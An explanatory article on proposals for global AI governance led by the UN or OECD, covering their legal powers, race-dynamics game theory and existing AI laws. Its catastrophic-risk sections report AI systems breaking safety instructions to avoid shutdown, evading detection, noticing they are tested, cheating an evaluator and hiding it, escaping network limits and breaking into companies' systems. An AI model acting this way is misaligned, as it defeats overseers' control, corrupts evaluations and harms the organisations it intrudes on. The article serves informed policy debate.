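# Proposals for a global AI governance framework led by the UN or the OECD, and the argument from catastrophic risk

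## What the UN and the OECD are and what rules they can make

Global AI governance is the attempt by states to agree on shared rules for building and using artificial intelligence (AI). Two intergovernmental organisations have done much of the work so far. The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states, nearly every country in the world. The Paris-based Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38, most of them rich. Since 2019 both have published principles and recommendations on AI, but neither has yet made an AI-specific rule that legally binds states.

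Many governments and some AI companies now want more than that. On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Two months earlier the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, had asked the UN Security Council for international safety standards. They warned that AI systems could escape human control or help someone develop biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The argument from catastrophic risk is that harm on that scale would spread beyond the country where a company built the system, so national rules alone cannot prevent it. At the same meeting the United States opposed a global regulator, while China asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and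 cross-border cooperation. Whether the UN or the OECD can act on any of these proposals depends partly on its legal powers.

### Who belongs and how each body decides

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, so Barbados's vote counts as much as China's. Budget decisions, recommendations on international peace and security, and a few other important questions need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Everything else needs a simple majority, though the Assembly often adopts texts by consensus, without a vote.

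The Assembly may discuss almost any subject, but it can only recommend policies to states. Its binding powers concern the UN itself. It approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, and a state that falls two full years behind on its payments loses its vote unless the Assembly excuses it. It can also set up new bodies, and no state can veto them. In August 2025 it created two for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a recurring meeting open to all member states. The United Nations Foundation (2026), a charity that supports the UN, says both came from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that member states negotiated in 2024.

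The OECD is smaller than the UN and has a stricter rule for reaching agreement. Twenty governments signed its founding treaty, the *Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960). Its members now include the United States, Japan, Korea and most of the European Union (EU), along with a few poorer countries such as Colombia and Mexico. China is not a member, but the OECD's *Members and partners* page lists it as a "Key Partner", together with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Key Partners join policy discussions and surveys but have no seat on the Council, where the members make decisions. The Council must agree unanimously to invite a new member, though it can unanimously decide to allow abstentions, so the United States alone could keep China out.

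Each OECD member has one vote, and a text normally needs the agreement of all members. A member that dislikes a text can block it or abstain. If it abstains, the text applies only to the other members. Abstention is useful for AI because a reluctant government could let the others go ahead without accepting anything itself. The OECD can also take decisions that bind its members, but each member must first complete its own constitutional procedures.

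### From statements to treaties with inspections

Lawyers use the term soft law for principles, recommendations and pledges that states or companies accept without legal obligation. The weakest form is a joint statement by political leaders. It commits only those who sign, and a signatory that ignores it faces only criticism. The Paris Call for AI Security is an example. French President Emmanuel Macron said in November 2026 that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, dpa-AFX reported. Macron also argued that agreement to its principles should be a condition of access to markets. Any national or EU law that imposed this condition would give the call some force. Guterres's proposed framework would also start as soft law. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described it as neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General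 to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

An OECD Recommendation is more formal. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the OECD AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD defines a Recommendation as a political commitment that is not legally binding, but it expects adhering states to "do their best to implement" it. Non-members can adhere too, and the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents to the Principles, including the EU, by May 2024. A government that disregards the Principles faces no penalty, but an OECD committee must review and report on how adherents are carrying out the Recommendation within five years of its latest revision and at least every ten years after that. The first review, in 2024, concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that parts of it needed updating.

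General Assembly resolutions are addressed to all UN members but do not legally bind them. The Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (UN, 2024), covers only AI outside the military domain. In the usual wording of such resolutions, it "encourages" states to develop regulatory approaches and "calls upon" them to help developing countries. No committee reviews each state's record in the way the OECD's does, so follow-up can be weaker than for an OECD Recommendation. However, a resolution can represent states outside the OECD. It may also gain legal weight over time, because the International Court of Justice has accepted that Assembly resolutions can sometimes be evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

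States take on legal obligations through treaties. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to national law or later agreements. The UN climate convention of 1992 is an example, and binding emission targets for individual countries came only with the Kyoto Protocol five years later. A state usually signs a treaty first, to show that it intends to join, and then ratifies it, which often needs a vote in parliament. Ratification makes the treaty binding on the state once the treaty is in force.

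One such convention, on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, already exists outside the UN and the OECD. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member state, so on this record all three are still missing.

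Even in force, the convention would let each party decide how to deal with private companies, which build most of the leading AI systems. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's main obligations to private actors directly, the EU will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". A party that broke its obligations would be in breach of international law, and the other parties would have reports, meetings and negotiation to get it to comply.

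Some binding treaties also require regular reviews. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, which binds all 38 members and several other countries, governments review one another's laws and prosecutions. The OECD cannot enforce the convention, but governments face pressure on their reputations because they cannot block publication of the results, as Infokava's *Ukraine joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2026) points out.

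A treaty with inspections is the strongest kind of rule, but none exists for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans all chemical weapons and requires its members to declare their stocks and certain chemical plants. Inspectors from a dedicated organisation in The Hague then visit the sites to check the declarations. A member can also request a short-notice inspection of another member. If a member breaks the rules, the rest can suspend its rights under the treaty, recommend joint measures against it and, in grave cases, take the matter to the UN. States that never joined have no duty to admit the inspectors.

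### The Security Council and the veto

When an inspection regime refers a serious breach to the UN, the Security Council can act on it. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. It differs from the Assembly in that all UN members agree, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions, even those they have not individually consented to. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, Chapter VII of the Charter allows it to order economic sanctions or the breaking of diplomatic relations, and to authorise military force where those measures fall short. The Assembly must refer to the Council any question of peace and security that requires action, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless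 the Council asks.

The Council has occasionally used these powers to make general rules as well as to respond to a crisis. In 2004, in Resolution 1540, it required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI is legally conceivable, and it would bind all 193 UN members immediately, without ratification.

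The obstacle is the veto. A non-procedural Council decision needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself.

The Security Council has acted against Iran's nuclear programme, but vetoes have also blocked it. In 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, reported Iran to the Council, which imposed sanctions that year. In 2026 China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution, backed by the United States, on a panel of experts for sanctions over Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The General Assembly, which has debated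 vetoes since 2022 but cannot overturn them, debated this one on 1 October 2026.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto binding Council rules on AI. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council in September 2026 that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. While that position lasts, the Council will not legislate on AI, though it can hear experts and company heads, because putting a subject on its agenda is a procedural matter and cannot be vetoed. The veto does not apply to the General Assembly, the OECD or a treaty that willing states negotiate among themselves. But if an AI treaty relied on the Council to punish breaches, the United States or China could block the punishment.

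### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI in 2023 and no longer is, so a rule that lists particular models quickly goes out of date.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of critical systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Security Council the example of AI that helps someone develop a biological weapon. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of all people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. If AI systems permanently took power from people, that would be an existential disaster even if most people survived.

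Loss of control means that AI systems act against human instructions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Recent incidents meet the first half of this definition. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill told Goldberg in an interview that AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the Panel, told the Security Council that some companies' systems had also tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Neither account describes a system that people could not shut down. Full loss of control would occur if, for instance, an AI system copied itself to computers its developers could not reach and kept working there.

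Verification means that outsiders check whether a state or company is keeping an agreement. Suppose governments agreed that no company may release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. An outside team with access to the model could verify compliance by running its own tests. A company's own report that its model had passed a test would not count as verification.

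### Timeline

- 22 May 2019: The OECD Council adopts its Recommendation on AI, with the OECD AI Principles.
- September 2024: The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI publishes its final report.
- September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- August 2025: The General Assembly creates the Panel and the Dialogue.
- July 2026: The Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
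- 23 November 2026: The UN and Barbados hold the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety.

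## Why a lack of shared rules is said to make an AI catastrophe more likely

Guterres presented the Panel's first report at a United Nations briefing in July 2026 and warned that governments and citizens would lose influence over where AI leads if it kept developing without common rules. Many supporters of a global framework go further and argue that the lack of shared rules makes a catastrophe more likely. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

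1. Some harms from AI could be catastrophic.
2. These harms would cross borders.
3. Each state or company gains by moving faster than is safe.
4. National rules alone leave gaps.
5. Shared rules would therefore lower the risk.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) came close to this argument in its July report. It wrote that international coordination on shared standards could reduce risks by avoiding a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety standards because the others might.

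### Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe

A catastrophe could come from people who misuse AI or from AI systems that escape control. The evidence on misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. In early 2026 advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. With the help of such models, the makers of the Firefox browser made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Defenders benefited in these cases, but attackers could use the same ability against critical infrastructure, so the models' developers at first gave access only to selected organisations.

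The evidence on biological weapons is less certain. The Panel found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents. But it listed this risk among its evidence gaps, because researchers do not know how large it is or under what conditions it could lead to an intentional pandemic.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) took a similar position in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain. They reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result is weak evidence that the models would provide this help. But the tests have become less reliable because models now more often detect that they are being tested, so a dangerous ability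 could go unnoticed before release.

The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reports are not fully independent. Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the Panel that wrote the other, at least two more experts worked on both, and the Panel cites the earlier report for several findings. But the Panel also needed wording that experts from 37 countries could broadly accept. Maria Ressa, its other co-chair, called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

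The Panel wrote that scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision. In laboratory tests, some AI systems had already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

Incidents outside the laboratory soon followed. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*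 (2026) reported that agents from several AI companies had hacked into other firms in recent months.

When the Panel released the brief, Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*). A goal is misaligned if it conflicts with what the system's users or developers want. People did stop the agents, so the incident was not a full loss of control, and the Panel gave no probability or date for one. Ordinary mistakes become rarer as a system improves, but the Panel warned that a system with the wrong goal can become more dangerous because it gets better at reaching that goal (quoted in Common Dreams).

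Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) rejected this reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. In their view, the agents did what their developer had built them to do. They argued that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces its norms weakly. They also warned against treating the agents' written reasoning as a sign of intentions, since it only reflects which outputs are plausible given the training data and the context. They would rather hold companies liable, which does not require settling how likely extinction is. The Panel's brief recorded that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists.

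Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, also doubt the extreme scenarios. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society slowly enough for people to stay in control, and that policies built around a future superintelligence could make things worse.

Most of this criticism does not undermine the case for shared rules, which does not depend on AI causing extinction or having intentions. An engineered pandemic or the collapse of several countries' power grids would be catastrophic whether a criminal, a careless company or a misaligned agent caused it. Tucker and colleagues' objection is stronger against the proposed remedy, because if the failures come from poor corporate security, national courts and regulators could deal with many of them.

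### How the harm would cross borders

Harms from AI can cross borders. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation, describes a case that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent from OpenAI, an American company, accessed an Australian government database of health statistics without permission. That was far from a catastrophe, but more serious harms would spread just as easily. An engineered virus would travel with its carriers like any other virus. AI models have found flaws in operating systems and browsers that are used all over the world. Once a developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its trained parameters, anyone can download it, and the developer cannot take it back.

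The risk comes from far fewer countries than it threatens. The Panel reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. These two governments could therefore regulate most frontier AI development, while nearly every other country would have to accept the result. Most countries also lack the expertise to assess frontier models. This gives them a strong interest in the rules the United States and China adopt, but it does not mean that all 193 UN members must take part for rules to work.

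Governments could also learn from one another's incidents. The Panel noted in its brief that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A government that learned of a new kind of failure abroad could check for it at home before it caused serious damage.

### Why each side might move faster than is safe

A simple game shows how two states could both take a risk that neither wants. They race to develop a powerful AI system, which is worth 10 to the winner, and each can be careful or fast. A fast state always beats a careful one, but if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Two careful states therefore each have an expected payoff of 5. If either state is fast, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and inflicts a further loss, L, on each state.

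Suppose L is 20. A state that goes fast against a careful rival expects a payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Its rival cannot win but still faces the risk of disaster, so it expects −2. If both go fast, each expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5.

| | State B is careful | State B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| State A is careful | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −2, B: 7 |
| State A is fast | A: 7, B: −2 | A: 2.5, B: 2.5 |

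States A and B each do better by going fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore go fast and get half of what they would have had if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful would not solve it, because each state would still gain by breaking the promise. A penalty above 4.5 for going fast would lead each state to be careful whatever its rival did. A penalty between 2 and 4.5 would work only if each state expected the other to be careful.

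If the disaster is bad enough that L is above 40, a state that expects its rival to be careful does better to be careful too. With L at 60, for example, it gets 5 from care and only 3 from speed. But if it expects its rival to go fast, it should still go fast, because speed gives it −1.5 and care gives it −6. Mutual care and mutual speed are then both stable, so the problem becomes one of trust rather than enforcement. With L at 60, a state should choose care only if it thinks its rival is more than about 69% likely to do the same.

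The result also depends on how likely governments think a disaster is. If they put the chance at 1% instead of 10%, mutual care is stable only if L is above 490. A government that doubts the warnings about catastrophic risk therefore has more reason to race, and its rivals have less reason to trust it.

The game assumes that a second fast state adds no danger. If each fast state instead adds an independent 10% chance of disaster, two create a 19% chance. If L is above 45, each state then does better to be careful whatever its rival does, so a well-informed government would slow down without any agreement.

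Some researchers deny that racing is in a state's interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. They argue that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes a state's opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a state could slow its rival down by holding back. The simple prisoner's dilemma leaves out this possibility because both states choose at the same time.

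*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that competitors respond to each other. Participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain these choices. It is uncertain whether governments would behave the same way, because the participants were playing an idealised game with no real disaster at stake. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

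### "Racing to the Precipice" and later models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

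The model also includes μ, which is large when skill matters more than cutting corners, and enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. They began with teams that do not know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains seε/μ. It also loses ε/n, because disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

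They also solved two versions in which the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones take more care. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, because a close rival pushes it to take risks. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for four sets of values:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
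|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, information also increases the danger, and the race is always safest when teams know nothing about capability, including their own. In the first row, two hostile teams that know nothing take full precautions, but the chance of disaster is 42% if they know each other's capability. Knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, though the order reverses when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, as in the last row.

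This result is a problem for any framework that would make states or companies reveal how advanced their systems are. But the teams in the model have no agreement to restrain them, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The result is also about knowing who is ahead, whereas competitors mainly learn from an accident report how dangerous the technology is. The model therefore gives little reason to keep accidents secret.

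More recent work suggests that secrecy can be harmful. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the study found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. In Gan's model, AI companies that immediately published all their capability findings would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

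Other models change who bears the risk or what the winner gains. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only developers who ignore safety are at risk, which gives them a private reason to be careful. That reason would be weaker if a catastrophe also hurt everyone else, because a reckless developer would bear only part of the harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which every team knows all teams' capabilities. A windfall clause is a promise by developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits. It would make winning worth less to them, giving them less reason to neglect safety.

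### What existing law covers

Some supporters of shared rules speak of a regulatory vacuum, meaning that no rule or authority covers a risk that crosses borders. Taken literally, this is wrong. Several laws already deal with frontier AI:

- The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies that offer the most capable models in the EU, including foreign companies, must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The EU can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
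- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
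- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
- The Council of Europe's convention will bind the states that ratify it once it is in force.

Older laws already apply to some harms involving AI. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, whether or not AI helped to make them, and victims can sue companies for negligence. The Panel wrote that most of the instruments needed already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. But lawsuits come after the harm, and in a passage that Tucker and colleagues quoted, the Panel also pointed out that courts would struggle to establish causation and reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for a single firm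 to cover. Hacking offences usually require intent, which prosecutors would find hard to prove if no human directed an agent's individual steps.

Existing rules therefore leave gaps, some of them large, rather than a vacuum. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during training and testing. California partly addresses this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention exclude military AI, and the state laws do not limit what armies do with AI because they regulate developers.

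Another gap is that none of these AI laws applies to a company that stays out of the EU market and does no business in the three American states. Such a company may face rules at home, as Chinese companies do when they offer generative AI to the public, but those rules do not have to require the same precautions. Open-weight models widen this gap because someone in a third country can download a model, remove its safeguards and misuse it, and the original developer can do almost nothing about it.

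None of these laws limits how fast companies may develop AI in general, so they do not remove the incentive to race. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not either. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to ensure problems are fixed. But it is voluntary and has no penalties, and NDTV Profit noted that it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A binding federal law could close several gaps, since many leading developers are American. But it would not slow their Chinese competitors, and American companies could object that it would make them lose their lead.

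### Whether shared rules would lower the risk

Gan estimated how much a common rule could reduce the risk of catastrophe if every company obeyed it. Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If three companies race, each using half its computing power for research on stronger AI, they get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on that research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow down only partly, so much of the benefit would be lost. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, would still leave a 54% chance of catastrophe.

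The direction of these results is more informative than the percentages, which Gan describes as illustrative. Gan took the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Delay helps only if safety research progresses in the extra time. Otherwise, a slower race can increase the danger, because people are exposed to risky systems for longer.

The models compare a race without rules to a rule that everyone obeys, but real rules are often only partly obeyed. The Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instruments but found little evidence of how well they work. A rule that only one side obeyed could leave that side worse off than no rule. In the game with L at 20, a careful state whose rival secretly went fast would get −2, compared with 2.5 if both had raced, and the chance of disaster would still be 10%.

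## The case for a framework led by the UN

A framework needs the right members, because a rule that only some rivals obey can be worse than no rule. Supporters of a UN framework want all 193 member states to take part from the start. They argue that only the UN gives every state a seat, that AI can harm countries that build none of it, and that a few governments have no right to make the rules for everyone else.

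### Why supporters want every state to take part

Most countries have had little part in AI governance outside the UN. The best-known count comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Guterres had formed this group of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society in October 2023. The group looked at seven initiatives, among them the OECD AI Principles, a similar text from the G20 group of large economies, and the declaration of the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. All but one of the 118 belonged to three of the UN's five regional groups:

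| UN regional group | Countries that had joined none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The choice of initiatives explains part of this result. One of the seven was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, so no country outside the G7 could have joined all seven. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, in which nearly every country had a say. Non-members can adhere to the OECD AI Principles, so some of the 118 countries may have stayed out by choice. But a country that adheres to a finished text has had no influence over its content, and this lack of influence is the main complaint of those who support a UN-led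 framework.

Countries that build no frontier AI still have to deal with its effects, and many are badly prepared. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from the *World Development Report 2026* that Gill cited and Head Topics reported. There are about three times as many high-income countries as low-income ones, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Poorer countries also have little chance of studying the most capable systems by building their own. In 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that developing countries hosted none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large AI models.

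At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, considered what would happen if an AI agent hacked a bank in her country. She thought that the laboratory behind the model should be held responsible and that her government should be able to cut off access to the model quickly, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Barbados could pass such a law, but a company that earned almost nothing there could leave. A rule shared by many small countries would be harder to ignore.

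Language is one reason for everyone to want these countries included. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the Panel, said that AI models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language, an attacker anywhere can make the request in that language. A developer in California is unlikely to find such a flaw without testers who speak the language well.

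Supporters also object in principle to rules that come from a small group. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). She also did not want them to receive standards they had barely helped to shape. Pakistan supported calls to slow down frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). It worried that countries already ahead in AI could use safety rules to keep the rest behind.

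Legitimacy can affect safety too. A government that considers a rule unfair may keep quiet about accidents or host companies that want to avoid the rule. The advisory body similarly argued that rules must be global to prevent a race to the bottom and to deal with incidents that cross jurisdictions.

The case for universal membership is strongest for reporting incidents, testing models and recovering from attacks, because each additional country adds information or closes a gap. It is weaker for slowing down the leading developers, because 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States and China, and the other 191 members cannot make either country slow down by voting for it.

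### What the advisory body recommended

The advisory body made seven recommendations in 2024:

1. An international scientific panel would publish a yearly report on AI's abilities, benefits and risks, and extra reports when new risks appeared.
2. Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year for a policy dialogue. States could use it to report, voluntarily, serious AI incidents that their own agencies had struggled to handle.
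3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems. The main standards organisations had issued 117 AI standards by mid-2024, but they had no agreed definition of "safety" or "transparency".
4. A network of centres would share expertise, computing power and training data with countries that lacked them.
5. A global fund would help countries that could not obtain these things in any other way.
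6. A data framework would set principles for AI training data and help countries to develop AI for their own needs.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate the other six.

None of these bodies could inspect a company or punish a state. The advisory body considered an international AI agency with stronger powers but did not propose one. Its members could not tell whether the optimists or the pessimists about AI were right, so they concentrated on near-term risks and benefits. They also saw practical obstacles to building a large international institution and preferred a light network that states could adapt. They thought that if the risks became more acute, states might need a body to monitor AI, verify compliance and enforce rules.

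Their caution made the plan easier for governments to accept, and much of it now exists. Member states have created the Panel and the Dialogue, the Secretariat has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the capacity network had 27 centres in five regions by November 2026, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). China was among the countries that had offered a centre by July, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The fund is still a proposal. These bodies can inform and train governments, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Supporters of stronger powers see the AI agents' break-ins of 2026 as a sign that the risks are now acute enough to reconsider creating an agency. Norway and Finland have since called for international control of frontier AI.

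### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote on 22 September 2024, days after the advisory body published its report. Guterres called it the "first universal agreement on AI governance" in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*. It was universal in that every UN member could negotiate it, but it does not legally bind any of them. AI governance is only one of its five objectives, which also include connecting more people to the internet and making online spaces safer.

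In the Compact, states promised to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. They also asked the Secretary-General for ways to finance AI skills in developing countries through voluntary contributions. They left the design of the panel and the dialogue to later negotiations, which lasted until August 2025. The General Assembly then adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote.

Under the resolution, the Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel must publish a report every year. The Dialogue lasts two days each year and takes place in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs write a summary that governments do not have to approve line by line. Both bodies deal only with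 non-military AI.

A common objection to the UN is that agreement among 193 states produces weak texts, since each government can insist on removing what it dislikes. Comparing the resolution with the advisory body's plan gives this some support. The experts wanted a dialogue twice a year, with one meeting mostly about risks, but states agreed to a single yearly meeting on all topics. The experts also wanted quarterly research digests, which the resolution does not require. The talks on autonomous weapons support the objection more strongly. States have held them in Geneva since 2014 under a consensus rule, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they only extended the talks to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

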